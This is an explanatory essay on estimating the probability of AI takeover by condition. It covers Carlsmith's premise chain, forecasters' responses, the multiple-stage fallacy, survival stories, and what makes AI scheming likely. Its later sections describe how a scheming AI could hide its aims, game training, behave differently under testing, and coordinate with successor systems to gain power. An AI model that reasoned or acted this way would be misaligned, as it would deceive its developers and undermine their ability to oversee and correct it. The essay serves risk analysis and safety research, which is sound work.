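# Estimating the risk of AI takeover by conditions: scheming, lead time and developer responsibility

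## What a conditional estimate of takeover risk says

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's future against the will of humans, whether or not humans die. Companies are building systems that can do more and more work without supervision, and the worry is that systems more capable than people might pursue their own aims and win. No takeover has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Researchers who give a number are reporting a degree of belief. People in AI safety give figures from under 1% to over 99%, according to *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a web explainer from the AI research group EleutherAI.

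A single figure for takeover risk is hard to use because people can reach it from different beliefs. One person may answer 20% because she thinks AI systems will probably be harmless but would defeat people if they were not. Another may answer 20% because she expects hostile systems but trusts developers to catch most of them. A conditional estimate separates these beliefs by giving the chance of takeover if something else is true, for instance that the AI systems are hiding their real aims, that the leading developer is a year ahead of its rivals, or that its managers would spend that year on safety. The estimator then judges how likely each condition is and combines the results into an overall estimate.

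### What counts as a takeover

Much of the disagreement over "P(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI ends in disaster, comes from people answering different questions. EleutherAI uses the term for the probability of AI takeover. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use it for the probability that humanity does not survive, and they are unusually careful about what that covers. They distinguish four outcomes:

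- extinction;
- near-extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, where AI systems become so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices;
- loss of control, where AI systems hold political power but may leave people considerable freedom in their private lives.

Only the first three are doom in their sense. Loss of control is still a takeover if it lasts and humans did not want it.

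Other common questions are broader. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI included one about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks language models the same question word for word. An answer of 10% could refer almost entirely to extinction or almost entirely to disempowerment, and it could include a good deal of harm that people do to each other using AI. "Catastrophe" is broader still. Cappelen and colleagues use it for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more, which humanity might well survive with control of its future intact.

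Seizure of power by humans needs separate treatment. A president or chief executive who used obedient AI systems to become a dictator would have done something terrible, but the AI systems would have followed instructions. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, puts the chance of takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with those of its developers) at about 35%. Asked, in effect, whether something goes catastrophically wrong in the course of AI development, he says about 50%, which includes the 35% plus authoritarian takeovers and other power grabs. He leaves out cases where whoever ends up in control, human or machine, behaves reasonably.

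| Outcome | AI takeover? | Doom for Cappelen and colleagues? | In Greenblatt's 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take control but leave people free in private life | Yes | No | Only if the AI systems use their power badly |
| A dictator takes control with obedient AI | No | No | Yes, unless the dictator proves reasonable |
| Terrorists kill everyone with an AI-designed virus | No | Yes | Presumably |
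| An AI accident kills millions and the rest recover | No | No | Presumably not |

Even estimates of "takeover" can differ in which AI systems they count. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* charts the guesses of Christiano, an alignment researcher, who put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. Of that, 15 percentage points are for AI systems that humans build, and the other 7 are for later systems that AI builds. Two people could therefore quote 15% and 22% and seem to disagree when both are reporting Christiano's view.

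### Three conditions

An AI system is *scheming* when it hides its real aims from its developers, and behaves well when watched, in order to gain power later. A bookkeeper is scheming if he keeps flawless accounts because he plans to empty the safe once he has the keys, but not if he is just bad at adding. In a July 2026 interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes scenarios about advanced AI, says that a capable system with the wrong aims might realise it has them and hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers could not simply test for the fault and fix it.

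*Lead time* is how long the leading AI project could pause before a competitor caught up. The project can slow or stop capability work, use some of that time for safety, and still be ahead. This is known as burning the lead. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) uses two mathematical models of such races and finds that a team with a large advantage may be able to implement as much safety as would be best for society and still win.

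A developer that may be able to lower takeover risk will not necessarily do so. A *responsible developer* is one whose leadership will accept large sacrifices, such as months of delay, to lower that risk. A restaurant owner who closes for the busiest week of the year because a refrigerator has failed is responsible in this sense, while one who puts up a poster about hygiene and stays open is not. Kokotajlo compares the sacrifice to adding seat belts and airbags, which make a car safer but more expensive, and adds that in AI part of the sacrifice may be time.

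Lead time and developer responsibility need separate estimates. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris warns that too much safety planning assumes a careful company with a long lead. He thinks it quite plausible that a clear leader would be irresponsible, with perhaps ten employees who take the risk of misaligned AI seriously inside a company that mostly does not.

### The arithmetic

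Write T for takeover and S for scheming. The conditional probability P(T|S), read "the probability of T given S", is the chance of takeover among the possible futures in which the AI systems scheme. Formally it is P(T and S) divided by P(S). The law of total probability then gives the overall chance:

P(T) = P(S) × P(T|S) + P(not S) × P(T|not S)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone thinks scheming has a 30% chance, that takeover has a 50% chance if AI systems scheme, and that it has a 5% chance if they do not. Then:

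P(T) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.15 + 0.035 = 0.185

The overall takeover risk comes to 18.5%. In a thousand imagined futures, AI systems scheme in 300, and 150 of those end in takeover. Another 35 takeovers happen in the 700 futures without scheming, perhaps because the systems sought power openly or because people gradually handed over control and could not get it back. Scheming is therefore present in 150 of the 185 takeovers, or about 81%.

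The law requires that the branches never overlap and that together they cover every possibility, but the conditions need not be independent. The need to cover every possibility is easier to forget than the need to avoid overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) illustrates this with a different split, between futures with and without a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment might come about gradually, without a catastrophe, so the "no catastrophe" branch belongs in the sum unless the estimator is willing to state that disempowerment without one has zero probability. The same applies to the "no scheming" branch. Anyone who only multiplied 0.3 by 0.5 in the example would report 15% and leave out the other 35 futures.

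A second common mistake is to confuse "takeover given scheming" (50% in the example) with "scheming and takeover" (15%). Published figures can be of either kind. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a sample safety argument for an AI agent at a company called RobotCorp. The argument is meant to show that the probability of harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000, with 1 in 40,000 allotted to harm from scheming and 1 in 40,000 to harm from mistakes. These two figures can be added because each already includes the chance that the agent schemes or makes a mistake. If the agent had a 30% chance of scheming, the limit would allow harm in up to 1 in 12,000 of the cases where it schemed. Both figures are upper limits that the company would have to justify, not estimates of what will happen.

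The condition also needs a clear definition, because two people could agree that P(S) = 0.3 while meaning different things by S. For example, S could mean that some AI system somewhere schemes, or that the leading developer's most capable systems do. The first is far more likely, but a takeover is much less likely to follow from it.

Some estimates multiply probabilities along a single chain instead of adding branches, as Joe Carlsmith's did with six premises in 2022. Cappelen and colleagues use four barriers: scientific obstacles prevent extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the AI systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people detect and disable the dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail, so their estimate multiplies the probabilities of failure, each conditional on the failure of the earlier barriers.

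### Why split the number at all

One reason to estimate risk by conditions is to find out where people disagree. Cappelen and colleagues imagine two people filling in their chain. The first gives the barriers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of holding, in the order above, which yields a 21.6% chance of doom. The second gives them 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which yields 47.9%. If they compared only the totals, they might argue about whether AI will ever be powerful enough to matter, though they hardly differ on that. The second person is also more hopeful about a ban. The gap comes from the last two barriers, so their discussion should start there.

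Splitting the estimate also lets forecasters say in advance which evidence would change it. EleutherAI, which has built its own model of a contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, complains that reports of AI misbehaviour arrive every month, some causing alarm and others not, with no agreed way to tell what they imply. Conditional estimates help match such reports to the probabilities they affect. If researchers caught ordinary AI systems concealing their aims, that would bear on P(S), and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example would take the total from 18.5% to 27.5%. If overseers reliably stopped a system that engineers had deliberately made hostile, that would bear on P(T|S). A fall in observed incidents is harder to interpret, because AI systems might be scheming less or hiding it better. EleutherAI therefore treats such a fall as good news but far from a guarantee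 of safety.

A conditional estimate can also help people choose what to work on. Halving P(T|S) in the example removes 7.5 percentage points of risk, while halving P(T|not S) removes 1.75. This favours work on containing schemers, but only if the two halvings are about equally hard, which has to be judged separately. Cappelen and colleagues find that the kind of work worth doing can also depend on the most likely route to survival. They suggest that if humanity's best hope is a ban, safety advocates should prepare to make use of serious accidents that fall short of disaster, as well as trying to prevent them, because such an accident may persuade governments to impose the ban. If the best hope is oversight, advocates should work only on preventing accidents.

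### Conditions that people can choose

Whether AI systems scheme by default depends on what current training methods produce. Developers can only find out and, if they dislike the answer, change the methods. By contrast, people partly choose lead time and developer conduct. A government can help a leading company keep its advantage or let rivals catch up, and a board can approve or refuse a six-month delay.

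*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is about choices of this sort. It recommends, but does not predict, Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Timewell's online explainer summarises the alternatives as sabotaging China's projects (Plan B), giving up some of the lead to work on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

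An overall estimate obscures how much such a choice could change the risk. Suppose that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and that the risk of catastrophe without it is 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 46.5%. Someone who wants to know what will happen can use that figure, but a government deciding whether to sign needs the risk with Plan A (15%) and the risk without it (50%), which differ by 35 percentage points. Cappelen and colleagues similarly remark in a footnote that the probability of doom given a strategy is perhaps more relevant to decisions about safety strategy than the overall probability of doom.

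Even those two numbers need careful interpretation. If governments would sign only after a frightening accident, news that they had signed would also be evidence that AI systems are dangerous. The risk given that news would therefore differ from the risk if someone had persuaded them to sign without an accident.

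## Multiplying premises: the first estimates and the objections to them

Much of the debate about estimating AI risk in stages concerns one example, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith set out six claims that together describe a disaster by 2070, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. Then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he cared less about the final number than about giving people something definite to disagree with.

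### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to predict what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He expects such systems to have a reason to seek power, because power helps with most goals.

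His premises, with his probability for each given the ones before it, are:

1. **Timelines (65%).** By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build them. The other 20% is mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools turn out to do most jobs just as well.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
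4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total, or about six Hurricane Katrinas.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** Losing power in this way drastically reduces the value of the future that humanity could have had.

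The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That is where Carlsmith's figure of about 5% comes from. The last premise is a value judgement, since someone could think the AI systems would make good use of the world. Takeover as defined earlier requires only the first five premises, which together give a probability of 5.4%.

Scheming, lead time and developer responsibility all affect Carlsmith's premises, but none has a premise to itself, so his six probabilities don't give P(takeover | scheming). Scheming raises the probability of alignment difficulty, because a system that pretends to be better behaved than it is could look attractive to deploy. But Carlsmith considers scheming a fairly specific behaviour, which he examined on its own in a later report, and he thinks dangerous systems could also be deployed because managers overestimate their control or knowingly take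 the risk. Competition and irresponsibility matter most for the premise about high-impact failures, where he expects less careful developers to deploy first and put pressure on the rest.

He considers these numbers rough. Putting in low and high values for the premises moved the total between about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He would also add a percentage point or two for disasters in which one of the premises is false, for instance because somebody builds an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to over 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Small increases in the premises are enough to produce a change of about that size. If each of the first five probabilities rises by an eighth, to 73%, 90%, 45%, 73% and 45%, the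 product is 9%.

### How other people answered

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked its superforecasters to assess the six premises. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records, mostly on questions that resolve much sooner than 2070. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, they first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and had a last chance to revise their answers in May 2023. Other reviewers, including the philosopher David Thorstad, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, answered nearly the same survey.

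| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Thorstad | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 80% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
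| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 30% | 65% |

The superforecasters gave the timelines premise, that powerful AI is coming, a slightly higher probability than Kokotajlo did, and they gave the incentives premise the same probability. The product of all his probabilities is about 200 times theirs, and the disempowerment premise alone accounts for a factor of 19. The two sides mostly disagree about whether people could still recover after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

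The superforecasters' overall answer is five times the product of their median answers to the premises. Such a gap can arise without any error in reasoning, because the median of several people's products can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose three people judge two premises. Ann says 20% and 90%, Ben says 90% and 20%, and Cat says 20% and 20%. Their products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median product is 18%. But the median answer to each premise is 20%, and 20% of 20% is only 4%. Taking the median premise by premise creates a composite forecaster, who in this case agrees with Cat but not with Ann or Ben. The gap can also run the other way. If Cat had said 90% and 90%, the medians would multiply to 81%, while the median product would still be 18%.

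The forecasters could also give an overall probability that differed from the product of their own premise probabilities, and the survey included a question about whether it did. So the gap between 0.2% and 1% may have more than one cause. The 1% better summarizes what the group believed about the whole argument, and the premise medians help locate where they disagreed with Carlsmith.

The group's answers to two additional questions show how much the wording matters. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. If it did arrive by then, they put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. This total need not conflict with their total for APS systems, because it covers another 130 years and a differently defined technology.

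Carlsmith moved his estimates only somewhat towards those of the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He was also reluctant to defer to them on the catastrophe premise, which he regards as largely a question of ethics. His case for holding firm is weaker on the other premises, and he partly accepts this. He would have taken some encouragement from higher estimates, so consistency required him to lose some confidence when theirs were lower.

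### Whether long chains drag the answer down

Kokotajlo's overall answer of 65% is well above his product of 44%. One of his complaints about the report was that it commits the multiple-stage fallacy, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a way of making almost anything look improbable. The standard example, as described in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four, so Silver's numbers then implied at most a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets were at 75%.

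Yudkowsky accepts that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, but he thinks people choose the numbers badly, mainly because they do not update enough on the earlier stages. For example, someone who imagines Trump winning four stages of the race tends to treat those wins as luck and keep her original view of the race, when the wins should change that view.

The error can be large. Suppose a forecaster considers a gloomy and a cheerful view of AI equally likely. Each of four premises has a 90% chance of coming true if the gloomy view is right and a 30% chance if the cheerful view is right, so she gives any single premise a 60% chance. Multiplying the four 60% chances gives 13%. But each premise that comes true is evidence for the gloomy view, so her probabilities for the later premises should rise from 60% to 75%, 84% and 88%. The product is then 33%.

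The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment might contain an error of this kind. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, warnings and safeguards have failed, and the people who failed to prevent that damage may not be able to contain what follows. But Carlsmith himself describes how serious accidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international bans, and notes that accidents helped to turn countries against nuclear power. A forecaster who had updated fully could still think that such a response would probably work. It is impossible to tell from the figure alone whether the superforecasters made the error or expected the response to work.

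The fallacy has two other parts. People tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make the product smaller by listing more stages. People also forget that an outcome may not need every stage. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as the final stage. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after his own estimate was cited as an especially bad case. He had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. He said that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, saw no serious alternative route to revival, and had wanted cryonics to succeed. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.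 But he argued that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating what share of customers will complete each step towards a purchase, and do much better this way than by guessing the final share directly. This comparison gives his defence only limited support, because a business can usually count how many customers completed each step last month.

Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. In an appendix he recast the argument with three premises, combining incentives with alignment difficulty and merging the last three stages. He assigned the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He acknowledges that this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

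His more important reply, made in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that refusing to split a claim also creates bias, because it can hide how many separate things the claim requires. A person asked whether AI will take over by 2070 may picture one vivid story and forget that somebody has to build the system, somebody has to deploy it, and everyone's attempts to stop it have to fail. Packing an argument into two or three premises can hide requirements in the same way. Showing that one method is biased does not show that the alternative is better, and neither Silver's error nor Kaufman's customers can show which bias is larger for AI. The objection does show that anyone using a chain should check it, by estimating the total directly and by asking whether they would keep each probability the same after seeing the earlier premises come true.

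### Which outcome needs everything to go right

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it more natural to treat survival, rather than disaster, as the outcome that requires many conditions to hold together, with the failure of any one enough for disaster. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%, and considered even that too low. He thought most of the remaining hope came from the possibility that AI would take longer than he expected.

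Soares supports this with an asymmetry between what people and hostile AI systems need to do. For humanity to be safe, he argues, somebody must use advanced AI to prevent every other system from destroying the world, and do so in a way that leaves the future in good hands. An AI system indifferent to people has a much wider choice of actions, because destruction needs less care. Suppose that ten developers must each avoid a fatal mistake, and that each has an independent 95% chance of doing so. The risk from any single developer is only 5%, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

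Carlsmith replied by asking what lay behind this view. He suspected that Soares was imagining a single system able to defeat everyone else fairly easily soon after it passed some threshold, and asked how Soares's optimism would change if progress were slower or such an advantage harder to get. Soares thought the case for such advantages was pretty clear. Their disagreement depends mainly on this point. If the first serious failure is fatal, survival does require every developer to succeed, as Soares argues. If people can notice failures and correct them, disaster requires both a failure and the failure of every attempt to correct it, which is much closer to Carlsmith's chain.

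Lifland complained in his review, on related grounds, that Carlsmith's premises encouraged people to ask whether some particular system would take over, when they should ask whether the world would ever reach a state in which nobody deployed a system that could. The second question can have a much more pessimistic answer when there are many developers and more arrive every year. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where a good player aims for a position from which she is likely to win instead of only trying to avoid losing on the next turn. For AI, such a position might be one in which the main developers had agreed to slow down and were using safer systems to police the dangerous ones. Lifland's own premises gave 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

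Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, including misuse of obedient AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems was important and that his report could have emphasised it more. Lifland replied that one can ask which states are stable without asking whether they are ideal. That seems right, and it matters for measures that only delay the danger. A two-year pause that leaves every developer free to resume afterwards may reduce the chance of disaster while it lasts without bringing the world closer to a stable state.

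Listing alternative routes to disaster, instead of the conditions it requires, can bias the estimate in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of routes can make an event look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Someone who gives 10% to every story she cannot rule out, because the figure seems modest, will reach that total without having judged disaster likely. Soares's way of structuring the problem therefore needs the same scrutiny as Carlsmith's, particularly over whether the routes are independent.

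### Listing the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues also start with survival, but they list alternative ways to achieve it, whereas Soares lists requirements. They call the success of each of the four barriers described earlier a "survival story", and argue against each one.

- **Technical plateau (scientific obstacles).** AI systems may speed up AI research, and millions of merely human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons could be dangerous enough. Flaws in current methods or a shortage of training data may delay extremely powerful AI by decades, but the period in question is a few thousand years.
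- **Cultural plateau (a ban).** Countries would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same for as long as the danger lasts.
- **Alignment (harmless goals).** Cappelen and colleagues expect the goals of powerful AI systems to conflict with people's, because resources are scarce and people will try to keep AI systems under control.
- **Oversight (catching hostile systems).** Every safeguard has weak points, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty off switch, and small risks accumulate. With a constant 0.1% risk of destruction each year, the chance of lasting 2,000 years is about 14%.

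The oversight argument shows what would be needed more convincingly than it shows that people cannot achieve it. The 14% estimate depends on the annual risk never falling, but safety methods might improve along with AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety will sometimes lag behind new capabilities, and that over a long enough period these lapses will destroy humanity. That follows only if the lapses stay frequent and serious. Critics have also challenged the alignment argument, including Rory Svarc, who defends alignment. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say it is unclear whether humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

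The chance of doom depends heavily on how reliable each barrier is. A pessimist who gives each barrier a 10% chance of working gets a 66% chance of doom, while a strong optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. The pessimist's estimate of doom is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to survival, which the optimist considers only about three times as likely as the pessimist does. Someone who puts every barrier between 5% and 25% should get a chance of doom between about 32% and 81% (the paper gives 24% for the lower end, which appears to be a slip).

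This approach mainly changes which claims each side has to defend. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to the paper, observes that people debating AI usually assume humanity will survive and then ask how likely a disaster is, while Cappelen and colleagues assume destruction and ask what might prevent it. A sceptic who calls every takeover scenario speculative then has to say which barrier will prevent a takeover, and that answer may be speculative too.

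### The same beliefs in both forms

The arithmetic is the same despite the difference in emphasis, as a version in Carlsmith's appendix shows. In that version, humanity has a 35% chance of escaping because nobody can build APS systems by 2070, then a 20% chance because the incentives are weak. The chances of escape at the remaining steps are 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. The total chance of escape is about 95%, as it must be if the numbers are consistent.

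People notice different things when the same estimate is given as separate premises and as a single chance of avoiding catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimates for timelines and incentives together give a 52% chance that the world both can build APS systems and has strong reasons to. For his total to be as low as 5%, he must think that humanity would have about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2070 in that situation. A reader who accepts his remaining estimates of 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% might object to that 90%, even though those four numbers imply it. The superforecasters, whose overall estimate is 1%, would need to put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at roughly 99%.

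Cappelen and colleagues use this to argue that doom has at least a 5% chance. If science or a ban has at most an 80% chance of preventing extremely powerful AI, then keeping doom below 5% requires at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight, which they consider a strong view. It seems less strong when alignment and oversight are considered separately. Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails, already has 75% confidence that one of them will work. To bring doom down to 1%, she would have to give each about a 78% chance. Combining the barriers can therefore make optimists seem overconfident, and splitting an argument into many premises can do the same to pessimists.

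The choice of form matters most for people with no firm opinion. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a 1.6% chance of doom with Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% with four survival stories. If she instead accepted Soares's structure and listed four things that must all go right, she would get 94%. Since she knows the same amount about AI in each case, her estimate is mostly a product of the form, and she would do better to find one or two conditions on which she has real evidence.

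Carlsmith's figures and those of Cappelen and colleagues also cover different periods, and rearranging the figures can't fix that. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, but most of that probability may come from worlds where somebody builds them later, such as in 2090. In a table that covers thousands of years, those worlds count as failures of the technical barrier.

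## How likely it is that AIs scheme

A scheming AI system and a trustworthy one can do the same work equally well for years. Their motives differ, but nobody can yet reliably determine a system's motives from its inner workings. Estimates of P(scheming) therefore rest on indirect evidence, such as arguments about what training tends to produce, tests that give a system a chance to misbehave, and investigations of systems that misbehaved unprompted. People also define scheming differently, which explains some of their disagreement.

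### Which cases count

Scheming, as defined earlier, requires both concealment and the purpose of gaining power later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) reaches nearly the same definition by narrowing down the category of AI systems that pretend to be better aligned than they are. Some of these systems also understand how their training works and deliberately aim for a high score in it, which Carlsmith calls training-gaming. A schemer is a training-gamer that wants a high score because a high score will help it or other AI systems gain power later.

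*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, defines scheming more broadly. Its definition covers any system that covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. The system need not seek power, and it may acquire the aim while in use, long after training. Some ordinary cases count as scheming under one of the two definitions but not the other.

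| Case | Hides its aims to gain power later? | Scheming for Balesni and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats on a test to get a better score | No | Yes, if it plans and conceals the cheating |
| Lies because its instructions tell it to | No | No |
| Behaves better because it recognises a test | Only if it wants power later | Only if it is hiding unintended aims |
| Has long-term aims, conceals them and waits for a chance to take control | Yes | Yes |
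| Has long-term aims and tells its developers about them | No | No |

Carlsmith compares the cheat to an engineer who cares only about his performance reviews. Such an engineer may fake results and lie about it, but he has no plans for the company. Developers can expose a cheat by making an honest and credible offer of a high score for bad behaviour, because a system that wants only the score has no reason to refuse. A schemer might refuse, because if it revealed itself, it could lose everything it hopes to gain later. Developers who have often tried to trick a system may struggle to convince it that the offer is real.

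An AI that lies on instruction is being deceptive, but not in pursuit of a hidden aim. Meta's Cicero, an AI system trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy, promised to support England and then told Germany that England had believed it. It misled the other players about its moves as part of the game, but it didn't mislead its developers about its motives. Similarly, if researchers order a system to pursue a goal at any cost and then catch it concealing that goal, they learn that it is able to scheme, but much less about whether it would do so without the order.

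Behaving differently in a test is the most ambiguous case. An AI system that recognises a test may have learned to be careful in that kind of situation, may have decided that the scenario is fictional and nothing is at stake, or may be hiding something, and its behaviour in the test is the same under all three explanations.

A patient system counts as a schemer even if it never harms anyone. Carlsmith points out that a very cautious schemer could do excellent work until it saw an obvious opportunity to take power, and that this work might improve security and safety research so much that the opportunity never came. His estimate also includes systems with mixed motives, as long as wanting power is a substantial part of why they perform well.

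### What a schemer would need

As in his 2021 report, Carlsmith assumes a system that makes plans in pursuit of goals. Given that, scheming has three further requirements.

To scheme, a system must know that it is an AI model in training and roughly what the training rewards. Carlsmith expects advanced systems that do real work on the internet to know this, because it is useful and easy to learn.

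To scheme, an AI must also care about what happens after the current episode. An episode here is the period over which training rewards the consequences of an action, so a system loses no reward by ignoring what happens later. A system that wants only to win the current game has no use for power next year, and so has no reason to scheme. But developers may give systems longer-term aims by training them on long projects, such as making money for a company over a year.

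Finally, the system must conclude that scoring well now will serve those aims better than pursuing them openly, usually because training alters systems that score badly. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, in which developers are training a robot to go to place A, but it wants to go to place B. It has two training runs, followed by three runs in which nobody will modify it. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, but training would then change its aim and it would visit B only once. By going to A in both training runs, it keeps its aim and can then visit B three times.

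The robot's plan may not work for a real system. Carlsmith imagines a man who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts his brain to make him a better bricklayer. By the end he might care about bricks, or at least prefer different charities. Training might similarly change a schemer's aims even if the schemer scores well. Its aims might also drift because, if every long-term aim leads to the same good behaviour, training does not favour any particular one.

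The reward for waiting is uncertain too. A system too weak to take control itself might have to influence its successor, which would have to influence a later system that could take control. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that its aims will survive training, a 20% chance that a later system sharing them will then take control, and a 50% chance that much of the resulting power would serve those aims. By these estimates, its plan has a 3% chance of working. A system with modest aims might do better to pursue them now, while one that wanted to reshape the world might accept those odds, especially if it gave up little by behaving well.

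Scheming would be more likely to succeed if AI systems cooperated. A system might help a more powerful successor, expecting a share of the power, or the two might have such similar aims that it would hardly matter to them which one won. Carlsmith worries about both possibilities, though he thinks people assume too readily that AI systems would make deals more easily with one another than with humans.

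### Would training produce one?

The main argument for expecting schemers is that many aims would lead to scheming. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible over all time would have a reason to do well in training, and so would one that wanted staples or happiness. Systems that do well without scheming need much more specific aims, such as wanting exactly what the training rewards. If training picked at random among all the aims that lead to high scores, the result would probably be a schemer.

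Carlsmith calls this the counting argument, and he relies on a weaker version of it. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to rule it out. He doesn't accept the strict version, because training might favour one kind of system even if many more systems of the other kind are possible. Similarly, if Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is little evidence of where he ate last night unless we know which food he prefers.

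Training can also overcome very long odds. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories still reliably build cars. Suppose that for every harmless aim an AI could have, there are 2<sup>100</sup> that would make it scheme. A hundred adjustments that each eliminated half of the remaining scheming aims would make the odds even, and a large training run makes millions of adjustments. This is reassuring only if training works against schemers.

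Training might select against scheming because scheming takes effort. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its aims and keep checking whether the time has come to act, while its overseers try to make traps look like real opportunities. Carlsmith gives a rough calculation for a model that can take 10,000 steps of thought before each output. If it uses ten of them to decide to behave well, it uses 0.1% of its thinking on something that earns no reward. Scheming also has an advantage in training, because it allows the model to have a simpler aim, but on his figures this benefit is smaller, at most about 0.0001% of the model's capacity.

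These percentages measure different things, and Carlsmith admits that both effects could be too small to matter. The calculation is also weaker for current systems when they reason at length before answering, because ten steps out of a million is only 0.001%, and a system with a memory could make the decision once and store it. But if the system does this reasoning in words that people can read, its overseers could detect it. Carlsmith lists readable reasoning and tighter time limits among the ways developers could make scheming a greater disadvantage.

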